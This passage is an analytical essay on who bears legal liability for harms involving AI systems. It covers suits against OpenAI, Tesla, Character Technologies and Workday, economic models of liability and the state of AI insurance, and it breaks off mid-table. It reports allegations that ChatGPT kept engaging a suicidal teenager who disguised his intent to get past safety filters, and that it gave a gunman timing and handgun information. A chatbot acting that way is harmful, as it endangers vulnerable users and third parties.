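OpenAI made both arguments in a case about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. The parents allege that the death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, and that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times.

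In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility for a teenager's suicide. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's argument that his misuse had caused the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part". Misuse would end the company's liability if it caused all of the harm, but partial causation would only reduce that liability. The company said he had broken its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. It also said he had disguised his intentions to get past its safety filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of support more than 100 times (The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*).

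The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). If that is true, the boy's conduct was a normal result of the design, much like the teenagers' driving in *Weirum*.

The breach of terms does little to show that the use was unforeseeable. A company that prohibits conversations about self-harm has evidently foreseen that some users will have them. OpenAI's point about disguised intentions is stronger, since a company cannot respond to a danger that a user successfully hides. But if the family proves that the monitoring system flagged their son's messages 200 times, a jury may doubt that he succeeded. The 100 referrals could help either side, because they suggest that ChatGPT often detected the danger but the conversations continued.

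In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Martin Hilbert (2026), who studies communication and computing at the University of California, Davis, proposes deciding such disputes by asking whether the user's instructions dominated the harmful output and whether the user got around reasonable safeguards. On this view, a company with inadequate safeguards remains liable even if the user evaded them. This is close to existing law, and it makes the quality of the safeguards central to the case.

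Older American decisions often treated suicide as a superseding cause. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court recognised an exception where the defendant's negligence causes a mental condition in which the person cannot resist the impulse. Hospitals can also be liable for failing to protect patients they know to be at risk, because preventing suicide is part of their job. It would help the Raines to show that ChatGPT worsened their son's condition, and did not just fail to improve it. Courts judge a teenager's conduct against that of a reasonable person of the same age, so a jury might assign him less fault than an adult.

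On 1 December 2026, families were still fighting OpenAI in court in San Francisco over deaths they link to ChatGPT, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026). It is still unclear whether the law will hold OpenAI responsible.

### The Florida State University shooting

The developer has a stronger argument against responsibility when the user commits a crime against a third person, because the user chose to hurt someone else. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told the accused man when the student union was busiest and, minutes before the attack, explained how to operate the handgun. OpenAI says ChatGPT only provided factual information and is not responsible for the shooting (Ars Technica's *Florida sues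 OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026)).

The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court in May 2026 (Joshi's *Complaint*, 2026). OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the accused gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow answered that the First Amendment's protection of free speech does not cover the company's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

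American law seldom requires anyone to warn strangers about another person's plans. California's highest court made an exception in 1976 for a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened an identifiable woman, but a Florida appeal court declined to follow it in 1991. The widow's case is easier if she relies instead on the duty to design a product carefully. The crime would then break the causal link between the design and the harm only if it fell outside the risks that a careful designer would guard against. OpenAI's policies prohibit using its services for violence, so the company can hardly claim that it had not considered that risk.

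She may find factual cause harder to prove. The gunman might have learned from a campus website when the student union is busy, and gun manuals are easy to find. If he would have carried out the same attack without ChatGPT, OpenAI did not cause it, however careless ChatGPT's design was. Evidence that the conversations strengthened his resolve or changed his plan would matter more than evidence that they contained useful facts.

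Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, does not have to win all these arguments. The state sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, seeking penalties and court orders. According to Engadget's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged 'exploitation of users'* (2026), four counts concern deceptive and unfair trade practices, and others concern negligence and product liability. A state can prove a company misled consumers about safety without proving that the deception caused a shooting. Florida's law allows a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, so 5,000 could cost $50 million. But penalties go to the state, and the victims' families would still have to prove causation to receive compensation.

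A federal judge returned the case to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked that court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. It would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT (Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*). He has also opened a criminal investigation. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October in separate but coordinated cases (Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

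Uthmeier also wants legislation that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on a company whose chatbot is involved in a crime, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. The White House, by contrast, has proposed stopping states from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful conduct.

### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

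A 2025 trial in Florida divided responsibility for a fatal crash, by percentage, between a careless driver and the car's manufacturer. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

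Tesla blamed McGee, who had his foot on the accelerator and had overridden the car's cruise control. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla* argued that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do and had let drivers use it on roads for which it was not designed. On 1 August 2025 the jury found both responsible and set compensation at $129 million:

| Party | Share of fault | Share of compensation | Punitive damages |
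| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McGee | 67% | $86.4 million | None |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |

McGee was not a defendant at the trial because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Florida uses proportionate liability in most negligence cases, so Tesla owed only its share of the compensation. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiffs could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla, less any credit for McGee's settlement. Punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

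In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal, so the award may still change. For now, the case is good evidence that a jury can find a user twice as blameworthy as the manufacturer without treating the user's mistake as a superseding cause.

The result could be very different for a user who is also the victim. Under a rule that Florida adopted in 2023, people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries generally recover nothing in a negligence or product liability case. If McGee had been hurt in a similar crash after the rule changed and a jury had assigned him the same 67 per cent of the blame, he would have received nothing from Tesla. In California he could still have recovered 33 per cent of his losses. Proving a user's misuse can therefore reduce a chatbot developer's liability much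 more in some states than in others.

### Blaming the machine or the reader

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that the chatbot on its website was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot in 2022 about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused to refund the difference. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal also saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

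In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) sees the case as a potential precedent for a duty of care over the chatbots companies use. The reasoning is persuasive, but the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts. The airline was the deployer, and the tribunal did not consider whether the chatbot's supplier was also responsible.

A California statute, AB 316, rules out a version of Air Canada's argument. In force since 1 January 2026, it applies to any defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In the pharmacy example, the statute would cover the laboratory, the software firm and the pharmacy chain.

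Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. A laboratory could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted on its own, but it could argue that no careful developer would have foreseen what the model did. The two arguments will often rest on the same evidence. The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes further and would also stop defendants from arguing that the AI had behaved unexpectedly.

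AB 316 also does not change how California divides damages. Since 1986 the state has had a mixed rule for most cases with several wrongdoers. Each is jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but pays only its own share of other losses, such as pain. Suppose $1.2 million of the pharmacy patient's $2 million loss is economic and $800,000 is for pain, and the laboratory is 30 per cent at fault. The patient could collect from the laboratory:

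$1.2 million + (30% × $0.8 million) = $1.44 million

The software firm would owe $400,000 of the award for pain. If it had only $200,000, the patient would lose at least $200,000. A California appeal court held in 1997 that companies in the same chain of distribution that are strictly liable for one defective product remain jointly liable for all the damages, so this split does not apply to them. The patient would therefore gain by persuading a court that the assistant was a product and that the laboratory and the firm belonged to the same chain.

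In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in the AI summaries that appear above its search results. According to Schneier, the court rejected Google's arguments that users can check the summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business. This appears to go further than the 2013 German ruling on search suggestions, which required Google to act only after someone had complained.

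The ruling casts some doubt on how much protection a developer gets from telling people to verify its model's answers. Such a warning does especially little for someone a summary falsely accuses, because that person cannot make readers check it. The pharmacy patient is in much the same position, since only the pharmacist could have checked the assistant's answer. But a pharmacist, unlike a casual reader of search results, has professional training and a duty to the patient, so a court might still expect more checking from the pharmacist.

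### Two cases with another company in between

Companies have also argued that responsibility lies with their customers. Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and never got one. He claims the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was not his employer and did not make hiring decisions for its customers.

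In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the main discrimination claims in *Mobley v. Workday* to continue. US employment discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, people or companies that act for it. The judge reasoned that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had given it their traditional task of rejecting candidates. She added that without such liability, a vendor could deliberately build a discriminatory tool and sell it to unsuspecting employers, and no one would be liable for intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

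The judge decided only that Mobley's allegations, if true, were enough for his claim to continue, so Hilbert is mistaken in saying that the court held the company liable. The employers would also remain responsible for their own hiring, so the theory adds a defendant without releasing the deployer. But the theory depends on the wording of discrimination laws and would not help the pharmacy patient. The patient's closest equivalent would be a claim that the pharmacy chain had delegated part of its own job to the software firm.

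*Garcia v. Character Technologies* came closer to a claim against the developer of an underlying model. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations on Character.AI, an app on which people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. According to Garcia's Senate testimony (2025), she amended the complaint in November 2024, and the company asked the court to dismiss it in January 2025.

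Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology, money and staff to the app and was liable as the maker of a component. Google replied that it was a separate company and had not designed or managed Character.AI.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, including the component claim against Google. Garcia's allegations, if true, meant that Google had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app, which is one of the exceptions to the rule protecting component makers. She also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies' wrongdoing, and declined to treat the app's output as protected speech at that stage.

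Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether Google's technology was defective or had contributed to the death, and no appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. The judge's refusal to dismiss the claim kept Google in the case but did not establish that Google was liable, though Hilbert counts the ruling among four landmark cases that do not let AI companies escape responsibility.

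An ordinary API developer would also have a better defence than Google had. Garcia alleged a close relationship involving former employees, funding and shared technology. The pharmacy laboratory, by contrast, sells access to thousands of customers on standard terms and may know nothing about most of them. A patient would have to rely on a defect in the original model or on the laboratory's role in fine-tuning it.

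### What remains undecided about API developers

Most of these cases say little about a supply chain because one company both developed the AI and offered it to the public:

| Company | Developed the AI? | Ran the product? | Another company between it and the injured person? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, in *Raine*, and the Florida cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tesla, in *Benavides* | Yes | Sold the car and its software | No |
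| Google, in the Munich case | Yes | Yes | No |
| Air Canada, in *Moffatt* | The tribunal did not say | Yes | No |
| Workday, in *Mobley* | Yes, its screening tools | Yes, for employers | Yes, the employer |
| Google, in *Garcia* | Allegedly supplied underlying technology | No | Yes, Character Technologies |

OpenAI cannot blame a careless deployer in *Raine* because it deployed the model itself. A ruling against OpenAI would show that a user's misuse does not always excuse the company, but it would not settle whether a developer is responsible when another business has written the instructions, fine-tuned the model or ignored a warning. A ruling in OpenAI's favour based on the user's conduct would not protect a developer whose model gave false information to a pharmacist acting in good faith.

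No court has yet decided a case in which an API developer with no special tie to its customer had to answer for an injury to that customer's own client. Such a court would have to settle several points:

1. whether a model supplied through an API is a product or component, or only a service;
2. whether a customer's fine-tuning can be a superseding cause when the developer sold the fine-tuning and ran it on its own servers;
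3. whether a developer can reasonably rely on its terms to make customers test their products;
4. how to divide fault when nobody can separate the effects of the original model from those of the fine-tuning.

Hilbert lists this division among the gaps in current law. He compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides to explain why a developer might be responsible for an answer it never chose. The maker sets the odds but not the result of any one roll. The patient could argue that confident and dangerous medical advice was a foreseeable type of output, and that better training or warnings would have made it rarer. The laboratory would not need to have foreseen the exact reply about warfarin.

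The comparison also helps to classify the software firm, which changed the odds when it fine-tuned the model. Hilbert thinks a customer who strips the safeguards from an API model should bear more of the liability and the developer less. That is sensible if the customer removed the safeguards deliberately, but much less convincing if they weakened during ordinary fine-tuning on the developer's servers, because the developer was then better able to foresee and measure the change.

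For cases where each company's share of responsibility is hard to prove, Hilbert suggests borrowing from the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, which makes a company that contributed to the pollution prove that it should not pay. A similar rule for AI would require the laboratory and the software firm to produce their tests and training records, or pay if their shares remain unclear. The patient, who has none of those records, would no longer lose just because the companies had combined their work.

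A non-delegable duty would address part of the causation problem differently. If a statute made the laboratory responsible for ensuring that someone competently retested each fine-tuned model, the software firm's careless testing would itself put the laboratory in breach. The laboratory could not call that carelessness a superseding cause, just as Ramona Rath could not escape liability by blaming her mechanic. The laboratory could still argue that competent retesting would have made no difference.

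## Whether contracts and insurance can keep developers careful

Even if a law makes the developer liable to the victim, companies can decide by contract which of them finally pays. Some economists conclude that if companies can bargain cheaply, their contracts will put the cost of a harm on whichever company can prevent it most cheaply, so it hardly matters which one the law makes liable.

### The bargaining argument

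The economist Ronald Coase made the general argument in a 1960 article. One of his examples was a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose the cattle destroy $100 of crops a year and a fence would cost $60. If the law makes the rancher pay for the crops, the rancher saves $40 by building the fence. If it doesn't, the farmer saves $40 by paying for the fence instead. The fence is built in both cases, and the law only decides who pays.

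The same could happen with AI. A deployer that had to compensate patients for wrong answers would pay extra for a more reliable model, and the developer would supply one if the extra payment covered its costs. A reference chapter on product liability published by FindLaw explains that if unregulated markets were efficient, judges would only have to enforce the division of risk in the parties' contracts. The indemnities in developers' standard terms would then do no harm, since a developer that lost them would charge more.

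The argument depends on three conditions besides cheap bargaining:

- Solvency: the company that bears the cost must be able to pay all of it. Otherwise it will bargain only over the money it has to lose.
- Shared information: the deployer must be able to tell whether the developer took the precaution it paid for.
- Paid victims: the pharmacy patient has no seat at the negotiations, so the companies will count the patient's loss only if one of them has to pay for it.

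### A $50 million example

Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that a flaw in a developer's model will cause $50 million of harm through one deployer's product. The developer could spend $300,000 on extra testing and retraining, which would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving is:

(2% − 0.5%) × $50 million = $750,000

The precaution is therefore worth taking. Whether the developer takes it depends on who bears the loss, assuming that the developer itself could pay $50 million:

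| Who bears the loss | Value of the precaution to that company | Does the developer take it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a deployer with $1 million | $15,000 | No |
| The developer, with no indemnity | $750,000 | Yes |
| The developer, with a full indemnity from a deployer with $1 million | $735,000 | Yes |
| A rich deployer that has indemnified the developer and can check the precaution | $750,000 | Yes, because the deployer pays for it |
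| A rich deployer that has indemnified the developer and cannot check the precaution | $750,000, but only if it is really taken | No |

In the first row, the deployer can lose no more than $1 million, so it would offer the developer at most 1.5 per cent of that. The victims would bear the other $49 million. In the third row, the indemnity is nearly worthless, so the developer still has $49 million at stake and almost as much reason to be careful as before.

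An indemnity from a rich deployer leaves the developer with no financial stake in preventing harm. If the deployer can check the developer's work, it will pay between $300,000 and $750,000 for the testing, as Coase would predict. If it can't, the developer could take the money and skip the testing. The deployer would expect this and refuse to pay extra, even though both companies would gain from a deal they could trust.

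A ban on indemnities, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, therefore matters most where deployers are solvent but cannot check the model, as may be true of a bank or a large hospital group. The ban does less to change the developer's behaviour when the customer is like the pharmacy software firm, though it may save that firm from bankruptcy.

Legislators could limit indemnities instead of banning them completely. The developer in this example would take the precaution as long as it had more than $20 million of its own money at risk, because 1.5 per cent of $20 million is $300,000. An indemnity limited to $25 million would leave that incentive intact. But the right limit would differ for every precaution, and legislators could not calculate it in advance. Outside audits could also help by letting deployers see what they are paying for.

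### When the liable company is too poor

The economist Steven Shavell studied the first row of the table in general form. In the model set out by Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, a party chooses a level of care, *x*, measured by its cost. More care lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*, which would cause a loss of *L*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises:

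*x* + *p(x)* × *L*

A party whose assets, *y*, are smaller than the loss will never pay more than *y*. If it is strictly liable and cares only about average outcomes, it minimises this instead:

*x* + *p(x)* × *y*

If a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, then the poorer it is, the less care it takes, and below some level of wealth it takes none. It may also enter businesses it should stay out of. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

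Shavell found that a party will start to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability, because under negligence a party that takes proper care owes nothing. This would support Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence, but Shavell treated care as effort that doesn't use up the party's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reports the opposite ranking when care costs money, as most AI safety work does. Neither rule gives a company with almost no assets much reason to be careful.

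One remedy Shavell discussed was extending liability to another party that has money and some control over whoever causes the harm. His model does not include a developer, but a duty that stays with the developer could work this way when small deployers are careless, if the developer can influence what they do.

### Making the manufacturer pay the shortfall

A later model, from Hay and Spier's *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (2005), includes both a manufacturer and its customers. It covers products that can injure strangers, such as guns and lawnmowers. In the model, manufacturers can make the product safer, users can handle it more carefully, competition keeps prices down to cost, and buyers can see exactly how safe each product is.

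In Hay and Spier's model, the best rule makes only users liable if they can pay for all the harm they cause. Users then handle the product carefully and pay extra for safety features that reduce their liability. If they cannot pay in full, they buy products that are cheap and too dangerous. Hay and Spier propose making users pay as much as they can and the manufacturer pay the rest, which they call "residual-manufacturer liability".

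In the $50 million example, the deployer would pay $1 million and the developer $49 million. The precaution would be worth $15,000 to the deployer and $735,000 to the developer, which adds up to the full $750,000. This resembles the AI LEAD Act's rule for developers that victims cannot reach, but with the developer and deployer in reversed positions.

The rule can also backfire when some customers are much more dangerous than others and the manufacturer can't tell them apart. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make:

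| Type of customer | Share of customers | Value of the product to each | Harm caused by each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 99% | $12.99 | None |
| Harmful | 1% | $310.01 | $300 |

If only users are liable, the product's price is $10 and everyone buys it. For every 100 customers, the benefits exceed all costs by about $296. If the manufacturer has to pay for harm that users can't afford to pay for, it must add $3 to the price to cover the average customer's harm. The safe customers then stop buying, because the product is worth only $12.99 to them. With only the harmful customer left, the price rises to $310, and the benefits exceed all costs by one cent.

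This is a more extreme version of the worry that liable developers would withdraw useful models from careful health companies. Hay and Spier chose the numbers to make the point, and the result depends on safe customers being more sensitive to price. If the harmful customers leave first instead, making the manufacturer pay the shortfall works better than making only users liable. An API developer can also distinguish between customers to some extent, for instance by charging less to those that carry insurance or pass a safety test.

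Differences in wealth among customers cause another problem. The manufacturer has to charge more for a standard product to cover accidents caused by customers who can't pay. A rich customer would then pay twice, once in the price and again after an accident, so manufacturers attract rich customers with a product that is safer than it needs to be. Hay and Spier conclude that making the manufacturer pay the damages its customers can't is still the better rule if enough of them are insolvent.

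The case for leaving solvent users with all the liability depends on buyers being able to see how safe a product is. That may be reasonable for a lawnmower with a guard over the blade, but a deployer cannot see how a developer trained or tested its model. The case also depends on manufacturers having no control over users after the sale, whereas an API developer can often monitor its customers and cut them off. When neither condition holds, there is a good case for making the developer partly liable, even if its customers can afford to pay the damages.

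### How weak rules for deployers can reduce safety

Legislators could avoid the problem of poor deployers by setting safety standards in advance. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines which company such standards should apply to. In the paper's model, a developer first raises a product's safety from zero to some level, and a "specialist", which adapts the product for a particular use, can then raise it further. Safer products earn more revenue, which the two companies share, but each extra improvement costs more than the last.

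In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, *s*. If the developer contributes *d* and they split the revenue equally, their profits are:

Developer: ½*s* − *d*²

Specialist: ½*s* − (*s* − *d*)²

The table applies these formulas to three sets of rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
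| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weak rule in the second row makes the product slightly less safe than no rule. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 regardless, so it stops spending on safety and still collects half the revenue. The specialist does all the safety work and earns almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues also let the companies renegotiate their shares after the rule takes effect, and safety again falls to 0.49.

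They prove that some weak rule will have this effect in every game of this type where the companies share the revenue. Safety drops only when the minimum is a little below the level the companies would have reached anyway. A strict rule for the specialist alone does not reduce safety. In the example, a minimum of 1 for the specialist would raise final safety to 1 but leave the specialist with no profit.

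The last row is better for everyone. Each company would like to promise more safety work if the other did the same, but without a rule, the specialist would gain by breaking its promise once the developer had done its part. Standards for both companies solve this problem, so the model supports giving each of them duties.

The model assumes that the specialist can always make up for safety that the developer left out and can never make the product less safe. In practice, a deployer that cannot inspect the training will often be unable to make up for missing safety, and the fine-tuning experiments described earlier show that fine-tuning can make a product less safe. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that regulators can measure safety perfectly. The size of the drop, from 0.50 to 0.49, is therefore no guide to what would happen in practice, but the developer's reason for cutting back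 is plausible wherever the law relies on someone else to catch the developer's mistakes.

### Insurance in 2026

Insurance could help meet two of Coase's conditions. It provides money that a small deployer lacks, and insurers have their own reasons to check how careful their customers are.

But poor companies have little reason to buy insurance. Suppose the pharmacy software firm, which has $200,000, faces a 1 per cent chance of a $2 million claim. A fair premium would be $20,000 a year. Without insurance, the firm's expected loss is only $2,000, because it can't lose more than it has. The other nine-tenths of the premium would cover losses that otherwise fall on the patient or another company. Shavell concluded that such firms may rationally go uninsured.

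The law could require developers to buy insurance. In Shavell's model, compulsory full insurance leads to the right level of care if insurers can see how careful each customer is and set the premium accordingly. If insurers can't see this, fully covered customers take no care. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, adds that such requirements may also keep some companies with few assets out of a business they ought to be in.

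A deployer's insurer could easily check some precautions, such as whether a pharmacist reviews every answer. The underlying model would be much harder to judge, because the insurer has no more access to the training process than the deployer does. The developer's insurer could demand access to the training process before providing coverage.

Many insurers have been reducing their AI cover instead. Older business policies often covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced an optional exclusion for general liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, including bodily injury. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence describes a parallel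 form for product claims, and a wider exclusion by the insurer W.R. Berkley for policies covering company directors and professional services. If the software firm's insurer had added both standard forms to the firm's policy, the policy would probably not cover the patient's bleeding.

AIG and several other insurers have filed their own AI exclusions with state regulators, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that the industry's withdrawal could slow AI development and use. But researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, read insurers' filings and found that most of the market had taken no stated position on AI losses, Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. A deployer whose policy doesn't mention AI may not learn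 whether it is covered until someone sues.

A developer with several insurance policies may still face an AI claim that none of them covers. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of 'Silent AI'?* that such gaps may arise because insurers are narrowing their AI cover separately in cyber, professional, directors' and employment policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

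Other insurers have started to sell policies specifically for AI. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Munich Re and start-ups including Armilla and Corgi offer limits of $2 million to $50 million, for annual premiums from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. The smallest limit would cover the pharmacy patient's $2 million loss, and the largest would be just enough for the $50 million example. A legislature could therefore require deployers to carry realistic amounts of insurance for ordinary accidents, if enough of them could get the policies at a reasonable price.

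### Can insurers price a model's risks?

Insurers normally set premiums by looking at past claims, but Lyons notes that AI has little loss history, and that one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 500 deployers policies worth $2 million each, and each deployer has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in a given year. The average cost is $10 million a year in both of these cases:

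| Cause of the claims | Typical year | Bad year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate mistakes by each deployer | About 5 claims, or $10 million | Almost never more than 15 claims, or $30 million |
| A flaw in one model that all 500 use | No claims | 500 claims, or $1 billion, once in 100 years on average |

In the second case the insurer needs access to $1 billion, and it would learn very little about the risk from 20 years without a loss. It could insure only a limited number of customers who use the same model, or charge much more than the average cost. Deployers' own mistakes are easier to insure because they don't all happen at once. This is another reason to keep developers responsible for flaws in the original model.

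Developers have trouble insuring the largest risks too. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the insurance market, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurance also did not cover all of the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Even a very rich developer resembles Shavell's electricity company if its model could cause more damage than the developer could pay for. For such disasters, neither liability nor insurance gives it enough reason to be careful, so governments have to rely more on safety rules that apply before harm occurs.

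In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier developers jointly own an insurer. The insurer would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pool money for safety research. The members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, and each would have money at stake in the others' mistakes. But they would also be competitors, which might make them reluctant to share information. A disaster large enough to ruin one of them could also exhaust the insurer's funds.

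Insurers could also encourage deployers to take precautions. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should offer full cover only to customers who manage their AI risks properly, instead of excluding AI. That would work best for precautions that an insurer can verify.

### Would deployers become careless?

If developers must pay for harm whatever their customers do, deployers may have less reason to be careful. Laufer and colleagues warn that requiring safety guarantees only from the makers of general-purpose models could give a "free pass" to companies that profit from risky uses.

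Supporters of a fixed duty can reply that the duty doesn't release anyone else from responsibility. The injured person can still sue a careless deployer, and the developer can still recover the deployer's share through a contribution claim, even where the law bans indemnities. The deployer keeps any duties that its profession or a regulator imposes. A pharmacy, for example, can lose its licence for unsafe practice even if no patient sues.

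A contribution claim is not always enough, though. Suppose the pharmacy chain's second check costs $10,000 a year and cuts the chance of a $2 million injury from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The check saves $16,000 in expected harm, so the chain should keep it. If courts blame the chain only when it drops the check, its expected cost from dropping it depends on its share of the blame:

| Chain's share if it drops the check | Expected cost to the chain | Does it keep the check? |
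| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | No |
| 20% | $4,000 | No |
| 60% | $12,000 | Yes |

The chain keeps the second check only if it expects to bear more than half of the loss, so the objection is partly right. If a court gave the developer most of the blame because the developer is large, that could weaken the deployer's incentive to keep the check, even if contribution claims were available. Professional rules that require the check would fix this better than a larger damages award.

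A fixed duty on the developer makes less difference for deployers with little money, such as the software firm with $200,000, which had little to lose under any rule. But the developer would now have to pay for the firm's mistakes in any task the duty covered, so it would have a reason to make the firm more careful. The developer could ask for proof of insurance, require test results before switching on a fine-tuned model, or refuse to supply firms that ignored its warnings. Some small firms would lose access or pay more.

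An open-weight developer can do none of this once someone has downloaded its model. A fixed duty would still give the developer a reason to test the model more thoroughly before release. But unless the law limited the duty to flaws that were present or foreseeable at release, the developer would have to pay for the mistakes of deployers it could not supervise.

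## Which duties should stay, be shared or pass on

The three views are easier to compare one duty at a time. Only the developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, but it cannot know whether a busy pharmacist has time to check the model's answers. A rule that gave all the safety work to one company would assign at least one of these jobs to a company badly placed to do it.

### Four tests for allocating a duty

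The earlier arguments about control, information, insurance and compensation suggest four questions to ask about any duty:

1. Can only the developer do the task? Some tasks require the training data, the model's parameters or a version that nobody outside the company has seen.
2. Can anyone downstream verify it? A deployer that can check the developer's work can refuse to buy the model, or pay more for a better one.
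3. Does one failure reach many deployers? If it does, preventing it once is usually cheaper than having every deployer guard against it.
4. Can the victim protect themselves or be paid by someone else? Criminals and bankrupt software firms seldom pay.

A duty should stay with the developer if only the developer can do the task or give someone else the access to do it, and nobody downstream can verify the result. The number of deployers affected and the victim's position show how important the duty is. These two factors alone cannot justify keeping the duty with the developer, because the developer is often the richest company in the chain even when it could not have prevented or reduced the harm.

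A duty that stays with the developer is non-delegable, but the developer is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. When companies share a duty, each is responsible for its own part. When a duty passes to the deployer, the developer is liable only for its own carelessness, such as hiding a fault the deployer needed to know about.

### What the statutes already require

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the audit law mentioned earlier. The voluntary Code of Practice under the EU AI Act dates from July 2025.

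| Law or code | Published safety plan | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside checks |
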